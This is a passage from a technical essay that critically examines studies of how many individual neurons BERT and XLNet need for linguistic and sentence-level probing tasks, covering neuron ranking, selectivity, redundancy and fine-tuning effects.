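
The rule also doesn't fully explain the numbers. On chunking, a score of 91.6% would have satisfied it, but the 750 neurons score 93.8%, so a smaller set might have passed. The search may have used a tighter tolerance than the paper states, or measured accuracy on different data.

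### How the answer changes with the tolerance

Durrani and colleagues searched for minimal sets in the same two models, with tolerances of 0.5 and 2 percentage points. Halving a set can cost surprisingly little accuracy, so a small change in the tolerance can make a large difference to its size:

| Task | BERT, 0.5 points | BERT, 2 points | XLNet, 0.5 points | XLNet, 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
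| POS | 400 | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| SEM | 400 | 250 | 400 | 400 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| CCG | 1,500 | 698 | 1,500 | 734 |

With the stricter tolerance, CCG supertagging needs 1,500 neurons, or 15% of the network. The change in tolerance alone would lower the figure for these four tasks from "at least 92%" to "at least 85%".

Even these sizes are approximate. On the test data, BERT's 698 neurons for CCG score 91.73%, which is 0.43 points below the oracle and within the stricter tolerance. Its 250 neurons for part-of-speech tagging score 2.34 points below the oracle, outside the looser tolerance. The search presumably used the development data, where the scores differ slightly.

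The two studies also disagree about which tasks need the most neurons. Durrani and colleagues find that CCG supertagging needs the most. In Dalvi and colleagues' BERT results, CCG supertagging, with 1,272 labels, needs no more neurons than semantic tagging and fewer than half as many as chunking, although they observe that more complex tasks need more neurons.

One difference between the studies is the amount of training data. Judging by average sentence length, Durrani and colleagues trained their part-of-speech probes on roughly 900,000 words, six times as many as Dalvi and colleagues. The penalties differ too. Dalvi and colleagues used the same small λ₁ and λ₂ for every task, while Durrani and colleagues chose them separately for each task and model, by maximizing

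0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_none − A_λ).

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when only the top or bottom 20% of neurons keep their values. A_none is the accuracy of a probe with no penalty, and A_λ is the accuracy with the penalty under test. The formula favors penalties that separate useful neurons from useless ones without lowering accuracy much. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, it gave λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01, which are 100 and 1,000 times the values in the redundancy study.

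### Ten neurons for comparing questions

Ten of BERT's neurons are enough for QQP, which asks whether two questions are equivalent. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that tagging words takes more neurons because the model has to store knowledge about every word, whereas for sentence-level tasks it condenses its features into a few. This may be partly right, but comparing two questions is hardly simpler than finding nouns. If harder tasks need more neurons, QQP should need more than part-of-speech tagging.

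Fine-tuning offers a more direct explanation of why a few neurons suffice. The QQP probe uses activations from a network already fine-tuned on 363,846 labeled question pairs. Because the task has two labels, the final [CLS] vector affects the model's prediction only along one direction, the difference between the two labels' weights. Fine-tuning pushes equivalent pairs one way along this direction and all other pairs the opposite way. Many of the vector's coordinates will then carry some information about the label, and a probe needs only a few of them.

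The scores of individual layers fit this account. Probes that each use all 768 neurons of one BERT layer reach 89.0% on QQP with layer 10, 91.0% with layer 11 and 91.1% with layer 12. The ten selected neurons reach 90.8%, so they probably come mostly from the last two layers, close to where fine-tuning trains the network to produce its answer.

Tasks with more fine-tuning data also need fewer neurons. The four tasks with more than 67,000 training examples need between 10 and 40 neurons in BERT and between 20 and 90 in XLNet. The three with fewer than 6,000 examples need 190 to 320 in BERT and 170 to 400 in XLNet. More fine-tuning may concentrate the information a task needs in fewer neurons. Small datasets could also raise the count by making the probe and its neuron ranking noisier, and RTE's evaluation set is so small that the tolerance amounts to about six sentence pairs.

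A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by ranking neurons for QQP in a BERT that has not been fine-tuned, but Dalvi and colleagues don't report such a test. Without it, we can infer little from the result about how pretrained BERT stores information about questions or whether the other 9,974 neurons are redundant with one another.

### Why large weights can mislead

A neuron's weight in a probe depends on more than how informative the neuron is. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, warn that ranking neurons by weight is sensitive to correlations among neurons, differences in variance and the choice of penalty.

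Ranking neurons by weight can understate the effect of those with high variance. Suppose neuron A takes the values 10 and −10 and has a weight of 0.2, while neuron B takes the values 1 and −1 and has a weight of 0.5. Neuron A changes a label's total by 2 in either direction, four times as much as neuron B, but B ranks higher. This could matter for XLNet because Fayyaz and colleagues found that the length of its vectors varies drastically between layers.

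Correlated neurons are a particular problem for measuring redundancy. If a signal reaches several layers through the skip connections, the λ₂ term favors dividing the probe's weight among the copies. Each copy may then rank below a less useful neuron that has no copy. When the search reaches the copies, it tends to add several at once because their weights are similar, so a "minimal" set can contain redundant neurons.

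The largest sets in the redundancy study suggest that the ranking is far from optimal. Three of them are close to the width of a layer, so they can be compared with a whole layer and with the sets that clustering produces at a threshold of 0.8:

| Model and task | Top-ranked neurons | Score | Clustered neurons | Score | Best single layer (768 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, chunking | 750 | 93.8 | 748 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
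| XLNet, chunking | 660 | 93.0 | 762 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| XLNet, CCG | 690 | 89.8 | 773 | 91.9 | 92.4 |

Clustering does at least as well without labels, though two of its sets are somewhat larger. The best layer does even better. For chunking with BERT, where the set sizes are nearly equal, ranking neurons by their usefulness for the task had no advantage over removing correlated ones. The published sizes are therefore upper limits on how many neurons a task needs, and a better search could well find smaller sets.

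The way the method merges its lists of neurons may hurt its results on CCG. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* notes that the original procedure takes about the same number of neurons for every label, regardless of how many are important for it. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five neurons from each, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. CCG has 1,272 labels, so the first round alone could add hundreds of neurons in no meaningful order.

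Durrani and colleagues report a result consistent with this. When they kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero, the original CCG probe scored 75.1% with the top-ranked neurons and 71.1% with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, the scores were 90.2% and 28.5%.

### Selectivity, and why smaller sets have more of it

A probe can score well by memorizing each word's usual tag instead of finding grammatical information in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily a probe can do this by giving it a task it can solve only by memorizing. They assign every distinct word a random tag and keep it fixed throughout the data. If "dog" draws the tag for verbs, every "dog" counts as a verb, whatever the sentence. Then

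selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes anything a linear probe misses.

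Durrani and colleagues computed selectivity for probes on all the neurons and for probes on the minimal sets they found with the 0.5-point tolerance:

| Task | BERT, all neurons | BERT, minimal set | XLNet, all neurons | XLNet, minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 14.5 | 31.7 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| SEM | 5.8 | 27.2 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Chunking | 16.3 | 29.2 | 22.8 | 28.4 |
| CCG | 7.3 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 24.2 |

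Selectivity rises in every case, almost entirely because accuracy on the control task's random tags falls. For BERT's part-of-speech tagging, control task accuracy falls from 81.6% to 64.2%, while accuracy on the real task barely changes.

A probe can learn real tags with relatively few weights because they follow patterns that many words share, but random tags have no such pattern, so it has to learn each word's tag separately. With 9,984 neurons and 44 tags, the probe has about 439,000 weights. With 400 neurons, it has 17,600 weights and fewer coordinates to distinguish words. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect when they restricted their linear probe's weights to ten independent directions. Accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% to 64.0%, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.2 points.

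The higher selectivity is good evidence that the smaller probes rely less on memorization. It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because a probe trained on 400 random neurons would also have less capacity to memorize, and Durrani and colleagues don't report the selectivity of such a probe. The comparison also favors the real task, because they chose the neurons for that task and reused them for the control. A ranking made for the control's random tags might have kept more of the neurons that identify individual words.

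Control tasks assume that the vectors cannot contain random labels, so any success in predicting those labels must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which probes a language model through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. By the usual reading, it was the least selective method compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score can therefore be misleading when the vectors make it easy to identify each word.

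Control tasks are still used, however. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to language models that write out their reasoning. It assigns control labels by position in the reasoning, because a probe there could exploit position instead of word identity. The sentence-level tasks in the redundancy study would also need their own control, since most sentences occur only once and a probe cannot look up their labels by word.

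### Choosing neurons by performance

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the probe's predictions on held-out data, instead of judging importance by the weights. Once a neuron is in the set, an exact copy of it does not improve the predictions, so the search skips it.

The difficulty is cost. Choosing 50 neurons from one BERT layer means testing 768 candidates for the first place, 767 for the second and so on, or about 37,000 sets in all. Retraining a linear probe for each would be impractical. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid retraining by using a Gaussian probe, which describes the vectors for each value of a property by a bell-shaped distribution. For English tense, it fits one distribution to verbs in the past and another to verbs in the present. For a new vector h, the probability of value v is

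p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h | μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) · N(h | μ_u, Σ_u),

where N is the Gaussian density, μ_v is the average vector for value v, Σ_v is the table of variances and covariances, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u. To test a subset of neurons, the researchers just delete the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from Σ_v. What remains is exactly the distribution for the subset.

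They applied the method to the last layer of multilingual BERT and tested grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured a reasonable amount of the information about a property, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Two neurons were enough to largely separate past from present tense in English.

Thirty-five neurons is far fewer than the 290 that part-of-speech tagging needs in the redundancy study, but the tasks are very different. A probe for tense chooses between a few values, while the part-of-speech probe chooses among 44 tags. The stopping rules also differ, since Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stopped when returns diminished and the redundancy study used a fixed distance from an oracle. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the better search.

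Real activations often don't follow a bell-shaped distribution, and when they don't, adding informative neurons can make the Gaussian probe's predictions worse. Stańczak and colleagues instead trained a single probe on many random subsets of neurons, so that it would work reasonably well with any of them. Across 29 combinations of language and property, this probe generally extracted more information from multilingual BERT than either the Gaussian probe or a linear probe trained on all neurons at once. They chose neurons for the linear probe by performance too, so the comparison tests the linear probe but not the ranking of neurons by weights.

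### A good probe or a good ranking?

Researchers usually judge a ranking by how accurate a probe is on the top neurons, and they often use the same type of probe that produced the ranking. A good score can then come from either one. Antverg and Belinkov, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, set out to separate the two. (Belinkov is also an author of the redundancy study. The paper separately examines whether the language model itself uses the top-ranked neurons.)

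Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe, averaged over labels to avoid the problem with merging lists. The second used the Gaussian probe's step-by-step selection. The third, which used no probe, averaged each neuron's value for every label and ranked the neurons by how much those averages differed. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random one. They tested all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, on up to 150 neurons, in 156 configurations. Each configuration combined a language, a grammatical property and one of three layers of multilingual BERT.

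In almost half of the configurations, both probes did best with neurons from the top of a ranking, worse with random neurons and worst with neurons from the bottom, as one would hope.

In the remaining configurations, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. This happened in most of the part-of-speech configurations. In others, the Gaussian probe modeled the activations so badly that the linear probe did better even with random or reversed neurons. Someone who compared the probes only on their own rankings would have concluded that the probe with the better score had found better neurons.

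Memorization explains part of the Gaussian probe's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe in every configuration. Memorization helps with part-of-speech tagging because many words, such as pronouns, belong to small fixed classes.

Each probe did significantly better with the top neurons from any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and significantly better with random neurons than with the lowest-ranked ones. With small sets, the linear probe was more accurate on neurons chosen by the Gaussian method than on those from its own ranking. With larger sets, its own ranking gave higher accuracy.

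In the redundancy study, Dalvi and colleagues used a linear probe both to rank the neurons and to test them, and they did not compare the ranking with a random or reversed one. The smallest sentence-level sets have 10 to 40 neurons. In Antverg and Belinkov's tests, the linear ranking did worse than the Gaussian one at those sizes, so even fewer neurons might have sufficed with another ranking. The word-level sets, with 280 to 750 neurons, are larger than any that Antverg and Belinkov tested.

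## Whether information is spread out or concentrated in BERT and XLNet

BERT and XLNet need similar numbers of top-ranked neurons for the word-level tasks. In BERT, these neurons come from every layer and one neuron often serves several labels, while in XLNet they come from fewer layers and each tends to serve fewer labels. Durrani and colleagues concluded in 2020 that BERT spreads out its linguistic knowledge and XLNet concentrates it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Dalvi and colleagues that XLNet is the more redundant model, because a model that keeps knowledge in fewer places should have fewer spare copies of it.

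### Where the top neurons come from

Durrani and colleagues trained one probe on all 13 layers together, ranked the neurons by weight, and counted how many of the top neurons came from each layer. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's top neurons come from every layer, while XLNet's come mostly from its lower layers, with none from its embeddings. For semantic tagging, BERT's layers 4 to 7 contribute most, while in XLNet the largest share comes from layer 1. For CCG supertagging, more of the top neurons in both models come from the final layers, though BERT's remain more spread out.

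Durrani and colleagues prefer this method to probing each layer separately because it makes the layers compete. But this can exaggerate small differences between layers. If a signal is slightly cleaner in layer 2 than in layers 3 to 8, the probe may take most of its neurons from layer 2, even though it could read the signal from any of the seven. Something like this probably happens in XLNet, where any one of layers 1 to 9 is enough for part-of-speech tagging.

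*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), an extended version of this work, reports that most of XLNet's top neurons for syntactic tasks come from the final layer. This is odd for CCG, because when Dalvi and colleagues probed each layer separately, XLNet's final layer scored 86.0%, worse than any other layer except the embeddings, while layer 5 scored 92.4%. A weak layer can still add something to the others, but I wouldn't expect it to contain most of a task's important neurons.

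Activation size may distort these counts. Fayyaz and colleagues found that BERT's vectors have similar lengths in every layer, while XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those in its other layers. A neuron with tiny values needs a large weight to affect a prediction, but the probe's penalty terms keep weights small. XLNet's embedding neurons could therefore rank low even though, on their own, they support part-of-speech tagging about as well as BERT's.

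Fayyaz and colleagues describe the opposite error in an earlier study of coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). The probe in that study learned one weight for each layer and gave XLNet's embedding layer a large weight, apparently to compensate for its short vectors. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalizing the vectors before comparing weights. The ranking procedure that Durrani and colleagues describe doesn't include this step.

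The rankings can also be unstable. Arps and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons for chunking on three versions of a dataset. For any two versions, only 21% to 27% of the top 10% of neurons were the same, compared with 10% expected by chance. If many neurons carry similar information, small changes in the data can change which ones the probe ranks highest.

### Neurons that serve several labels

Durrani and colleagues also counted how many neurons each label contributed to the final set. Some labels, such as interjections and the word "to", needed few neurons in every model they studied, while plural proper nouns needed many. In the 2023 count, determiners and numbers needed as few as 10. Durrani and colleagues suggest that nouns and verbs need more because they occur in more varied contexts.

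The counts per label are much smaller in XLNet than in BERT, although both models need about 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging. This is possible because the ranking method takes the top neurons from a separate list for each label until the combined set is large enough, and a neuron can be on more than one list. With 44 labels and no overlap between lists, each label would contribute about 9 neurons to a set of 400. If every neuron were on five lists, each label would contribute about 45.

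Smaller counts therefore mean that XLNet's labels share fewer neurons, as Durrani and colleagues concluded. Both searches stopped at the same total, so the counts don't show that XLNet represents nouns with fewer neurons than BERT does. Durrani and colleagues point out that less sharing should make the neurons for one phenomenon easier to isolate.

Both models have some neurons with a fairly clear role. The words that most strongly activate neuron 618 in BERT's layer 5 are the numbers 360, 370, 712, 14.24 and 550. In XLNet's layer 1, neuron 557 responds most to place names such as Minneapolis and Kobe. Other neurons have less clear roles. A BERT neuron for "-ing" verbs also responds to "creates", and an XLNet neuron for verbs such as "achieves" also responds to "installments".

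### Keeping only a fifth of the neurons

If XLNet concentrates its knowledge, its top-ranked neurons should do most of the work and its bottom-ranked ones very little. Durrani and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They kept the top, random or bottom 20% of neurons, set all the others to zero, and reused the original probe without retraining it. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Model | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
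|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | BERT | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Part of speech | XLNet | 96.1 | 92.3 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
| Semantic tags | BERT | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Semantic tags | XLNet | 92.6 | 90.7 | 72.1 | 25.4 |
| Chunking | BERT | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Chunking | XLNet | 94.2 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 46.7 |
| CCG | BERT | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |
| CCG | XLNet | 92.6 | 76.5 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

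XLNet's top neurons do better than BERT's on all four tasks, by 0.2 to 6.4 points, and its bottom neurons do much worse than BERT's on semantic tagging and chunking. These results fit the idea that information is more concentrated in XLNet. But on part-of-speech tagging, the bottom fifth of neurons scores 44.6% in XLNet and only 16.9% in BERT, and a random fifth also scores far higher in XLNet. XLNet's bottom fifth is also slightly better than BERT's on CCG.

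The test is also a poor measure of how much information the neurons hold, because it reuses the old probe. Setting a neuron to zero can make the probe's predictions worse even when the neuron is uninformative. Suppose a neuron averages 5 and has a weight of 0.4 for "noun", so it adds about 2 to the noun total for every word. Without those 2 points, the probe will choose "noun" less often, even if the neuron never helped it tell nouns from other words. Durrani and colleagues also chose the penalties partly to make the gap between top and bottom neurons large.

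### Training a new probe on the same neurons

In the 2023 study, Durrani and colleagues trained new probes on the neurons they kept, using 5% of the network (499 neurons) for part-of-speech and semantic tagging and 10% (999) for chunking:

| Task | Model | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | BERT | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Part of speech | XLNet | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
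| Semantic tags | BERT | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Semantic tags | XLNet | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| Chunking | BERT | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Chunking | XLNet | 94.2 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

The large differences between BERT and XLNet almost disappear. In both models, random neurons score within three points of the top neurons. XLNet's bottom neurons do somewhat worse than BERT's on part-of-speech and semantic tagging, and somewhat better on chunking. If XLNet concentrates word-level information more than BERT does, the difference is small.

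These scores are less impressive for part-of-speech tagging than they look, because a probe using only BERT's embeddings reaches about 90%. The bottom neurons score 93.2%, roughly halfway between that and the score for all neurons.

Clustering may select neurons better than random choice does. At a threshold of 0.7, clustering left 792 BERT neurons, which scored 96.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 93.2% on semantic tagging. The 499 random neurons scored 2.1 and 3.2 points lower, but some of that gap is due to the clustered set being larger.

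### Wu and colleagues' localization score

Probes can only measure how a model distributes information about labels that someone has chosen. Wu and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no labels, so they compared individual neurons and whole layers. For each neuron in a layer, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another layer, and averaged these values over the first layer's neurons. They also compared the two layers as wholes, using a form of canonical correlation analysis. A layer's localization score is

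average neuron-level similarity − average representation-level similarity,

where both averages cover its comparisons with all the other layers, including those of other models.

If a layer of 768 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance is compared with an exact copy of itself, the neuron-level and representation-level similarities are both 1, so their difference is 0. If the copy is randomly rotated, the representation-level similarity remains 1, but each neuron's similarity to its best match falls to roughly 0.1. The difference is then about −0.9, because the two layers contain the same information but have no closely matching neurons.

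The score mostly rises with depth in every model Wu and colleagues studied, though in BERT and XLNet it falls first, and in XLNet it falls again near the top. They interpret the rise as information becoming more localized in higher layers. But the score can also rise because representation-level similarity falls. They found that lower layers are more similar across architectures than higher ones, which would lower the scores of the lower layers even if neurons were equally specialized throughout.

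High correlation between individual neurons counts as localization in this score, whereas Dalvi and colleagues treat it as redundancy. A model can therefore have a high score even if it stores the same information in many duplicate neurons.

Different models have few matching neurons, even when their layers are similar overall. Wu and colleagues found the highest similarity between models when they predicted each neuron in one model from a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer of the other. A signal in one BERT neuron may therefore correspond to a combination of many neurons in XLNet. The number of neurons needed for a task depends partly on how the model's information aligns with individual neurons.

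### What fine-tuning changes

BERT and XLNet differ far more after fine-tuning. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks and then probed them for word-level knowledge. BERT generally kept this knowledge up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall as early as layer 5, and near the top it dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The top-ranked neurons also shifted toward the lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in BERT.

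New probes on the top 5% of neurons still tagged parts of speech with about 95% accuracy or better in all three models. The bottom neurons gave very different results. The table uses the revised figures from the 2023 study, except for one column of the original chunking results:

| Fine-tuned on | Training examples | BERT, POS, bottom 5% | RoBERTa, POS, bottom 5% | XLNet, POS, bottom 5% | XLNet, chunking, bottom 10% (2021) | XLNet, chunking, bottom 10% (2023) |
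|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 93.2 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 78.8 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 83.8 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.4 | 60.4 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 80.3 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 79.4 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 41.1 | 44.5 | 85.0 |

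Durrani and colleagues concluded that linguistic information becomes less redundant in XLNet and RoBERTa but stays spread out in BERT. The part-of-speech results support this, although the revised chunking figures make the change in XLNet look much smaller.

The test may also exaggerate how much redundancy XLNet loses. The bottom 5% contains 499 neurons, so they could all come from a single layer, which has 768. If fine-tuning removed word-level information from the final layer, a probe on those neurons would fail even if the lower layers still held many copies of that information. The bottom 10% cannot fit in one layer, which may be why the revised chunking scores hold up better. Probing random neurons from the fine-tuned models would be a fairer test, but Durrani and colleagues report only the top and bottom sets.

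They suggest that the models keep linguistic knowledge in their upper layers for RTE, MRPC and STS-B because these tasks depend on it more. But these three tasks also have the fewest training examples, and longer training on the larger datasets could have overwritten more of the network, whatever the task required. Fine-tuning on equal-sized samples of each dataset would help separate the two explanations.

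Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the top layers less localized. This is compatible with Durrani and colleagues' results because the two groups use "localized" differently. If fine-tuning changes the top layers a great deal, their neurons will have fewer close matches elsewhere, which lowers Wu and colleagues' score. The same change can remove word-level information from those layers and leave it concentrated in lower layers.

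### Is XLNet more redundant than BERT?

Dalvi and colleagues base their claim on the number of single layers that suffice for each task. Other measures often favor BERT or show little difference:

| Measure | BERT | XLNet | More redundant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that suffice alone, total for four word-level tasks | 39 | 35 | BERT, slightly |
| Layers that suffice alone, total for seven sentence-level tasks | 15 | 38 | XLNet |
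| Neurons left by clustering at 0.1, word-level | 6,811 | 9,007 | BERT |
| Neurons left by clustering at 0.1, sentence-level | 8,793 | 8,216 | XLNet, slightly |
| Neurons left by clustering at 0.7, all tasks | 1,488 | 1,514 | about equal |
| Average minimal set, word-level | 425 | 480 | BERT, slightly |
| Average minimal set, sentence-level | 130 | 153 | BERT, slightly |
| POS accuracy, random 5% of neurons | 94.1 | 95.2 | XLNet, slightly |
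| POS accuracy, bottom 5% of neurons | 93.2 | 91.2 | BERT, slightly |
| POS accuracy, bottom 5%, average after six fine-tunings | 93.2 | 56.9 | BERT |

The only strong evidence that XLNet is more redundant than BERT comes from the sentence-level layer counts, where XLNet's lead holds under a stricter standard. After fine-tuning on a sentence-level task, more of XLNet's layers than BERT's can do that task. The general claim that XLNet is more redundant is too broad, because its pretrained word-level knowledge is no more redundant than BERT's. BERT's small lead on the word-level counts does not hold under a stricter standard, and XLNet's apparent lead in the clustering results at a threshold of 0.7 came from averaging over different tasks.

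Fine-tuning could explain both XLNet's lead on sentence-level tasks and its loss of word-level information. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned both models on MNLI and found that XLNet's vectors changed drastically, while in BERT mainly the top layers changed. For MNLI, XLNet's last layers were about as good as BERT's or worse before fine-tuning, but better afterward. If fine-tuning encodes the answer in more of XLNet's layers, more of them will suffice for the task, and more may lose grammatical information as the answer replaces it.

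Fayyaz and colleagues measured this loss by probing how much the vectors compress the labels, compared with sending the labels alone. For grammatical relations between words, compression in the last layer fell from 7.3 to 3.1 in XLNet, but only from 11.1 to 9.8 in BERT. In each model's best layer, where this grammatical information was strongest, compression fell less in XLNet (from 14.1 to 13.5) than in BERT (from 15.3 to 13.8).

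Dalvi and colleagues offer another explanation, that XLNet learns high-level concepts in earlier layers and passes them to the layers above. There is also some evidence for this, since Fayyaz and colleagues found that, even before fine-tuning, the best features for MNLI were in shallower layers of XLNet than of BERT. Dalvi and colleagues also took XLNet's surplus of sufficient layers as a sign that it would tolerate the removal of upper layers well, but that is a separate claim about the running model.

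### Whether the training objective is responsible

BERT and XLNet learn to predict words in different ways, which could affect where they store information. Fayyaz and colleagues also studied ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words in a text. ELECTRA stores more linguistic knowledge in its deeper layers than BERT and XLNet, perhaps because detecting replacements requires more attention to context than recovering particular words.

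During pretraining, XLNet keeps two vectors for each token. The model uses the first, which doesn't include the token's identity, to predict the token. The second includes the token's identity and provides context for predicting the other tokens. Probes and fine-tuned classifiers use the second vector, but the pretraining loss doesn't depend on its value after the last block, because the model makes its predictions from the first. This could explain why XLNet's final layer is so poor for word-level tasks and why fine-tuning changes it so much.

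RoBERTa is evidence that the training objective is not the whole explanation. It learns to fill in masked words, like BERT, but after fine-tuning it loses word-level knowledge from its upper layers, as XLNet does. RoBERTa and the released XLNet both learned from far more text than BERT, so the amount of training could also matter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons have a similar problem, since models from different families usually have different training data.

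To isolate the objective, a researcher would have to pretrain the same architecture on the same text for the same number of steps, changing only how it learns to predict words. One way would be to train XLNet's architecture to fill in masked words, which would keep XLNet's treatment of position. Comparing BERT with the XLNet-base that Yang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia and books would take less compute, but it would not separate the effect of the objective from that of the position scheme. Either experiment would need several training runs per model, because many of the differences between BERT and XLNet are only a point or two, and two copies of BERT with different starting weights might differ by as much.

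## Using the measurements to build cheaper classifiers

Dalvi and colleagues turned their measurements into a procedure for finding which parts of BERT or XLNet a user can skip for a given task, such as part-of-speech tagging. On the word-level tasks, the procedure makes BERT run 2.8 times as fast and XLNet 6.2 times as fast, and lowers accuracy by about one point. The speedups come entirely from running fewer layers, because dropping neurons shrinks the classifier but leaves the network as wide as before.

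### From 9,984 features to 300

A classifier on top of a frozen model has two costs. The text has to pass through all 12 blocks, and the classifier then has to handle 9,984 inputs, which makes it slow to train and prone to overfitting when labeled data is scarce. The procedure reduces both costs in three steps:

1. Find the lowest layer at which a probe scores within 1% of the oracle. This probe reads the chosen layer and every layer below it, so the network can stop there. The step removes layers that the task doesn't need.
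2. Cluster the remaining neurons by correlation and keep one from each group. This removes general redundancy, the signals that the model holds more than once.
3. Rank the neurons that are left by their weights in a probe, and keep the smallest set that performs well enough. This removes neurons that the task doesn't need. Clustering and ranking together may cost another 1%.

Part-of-speech tagging with BERT goes through these stages:

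| Stage | Features | Parameters in the forward pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 9,984 | 110 million | 95.2% |
| After layer selection | 2,304 | 37 million | 94.8% |
| After clustering and ranking | 300 | 37 million | 93.9% |

The 2,304 features come from the embedding layer, layer 1 and layer 2, which have 768 neurons each. About 23 million of the remaining 37 million parameters are in the embedding table, which needs little arithmetic because the model only looks up one row per token. With two of the twelve blocks left, the amount of arithmetic falls to roughly a sixth, a larger reduction than in the parameter count.

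Clustering and ranking discard another 2,004 features without changing the number of parameters in use. Both blocks still compute all 768 coordinates, because attention and the feed-forward network mix them and layer normalization uses the mean and variance of the whole vector. The final classifier also makes about a quarter more errors than the oracle.

### Results for each task

The table gives the number of layers kept (counting the embeddings as one) and the final number of features. It also gives the oracle score, the score after layer selection and the final score, all in percent.

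| Task | BERT layers | BERT features | BERT scores | XLNet layers | XLNet features | XLNet scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 3 | 300 | 95.2 → 94.8 → 93.9 | 2 | 300 | 95.9 → 96.3 → 95.6 |
| SEM | 3 | 400 | 92.0 → 91.2 → 90.1 | 2 | 400 | 92.5 → 92.9 → 91.9 |
| CCG | 8 | 400 | 90.1 → 89.2 → 90.2 | 3 | 300 | 90.8 → 90.3 → 89.5 |
| Chunking | 7 | 600 | 94.6 → 94.0 → 93.7 | 3 | 600 | 94.2 → 93.5 → 91.8 |
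| SST-2 | 8 | 30 | 90.6 → 88.2 → 87.0 | 6 | 50 | 92.4 → 88.2 → 87.5 |
| MRPC | 12 | 100 | 86.0 → 86.0 → 86.3 | 9 | 100 | 86.5 → 86.0 → 89.0 |
| MNLI | 12 | 30 | 81.7 → 81.6 → 81.3 | 8 | 50 | 78.9 → 79.9 → 78.4 |
| QNLI | 12 | 10 | 90.2 → 89.9 → 89.1 | 8 | 200 | 88.7 → 88.8 → 88.3 |
| QQP | 12 | 20 | 91.2 → 90.9 → 89.9 | 6 | 100 | 87.2 → 89.3 → 88.8 |
| RTE | 13 | 30 | 69.3 → 69.3 → 65.7 | 11 | 100 | 71.1 → 71.1 → 69.0 |
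| STS-B | 12 | 400 | 89.7 → 89.1 → 88.6 | 9 | 400 | 88.9 → 88.1 → 87.2 |

The two 1% tolerances together allow a final score about 2% below the oracle's, and 16 of the 22 results are within that limit. The paper's abstract contains a looser claim, that the procedure keeps 97% of the performance with at most 10% of the neurons. No task uses more than about 6% of the neurons, and the averages are all above 97%, but SST-2 in both models and RTE in BERT are below 97%.

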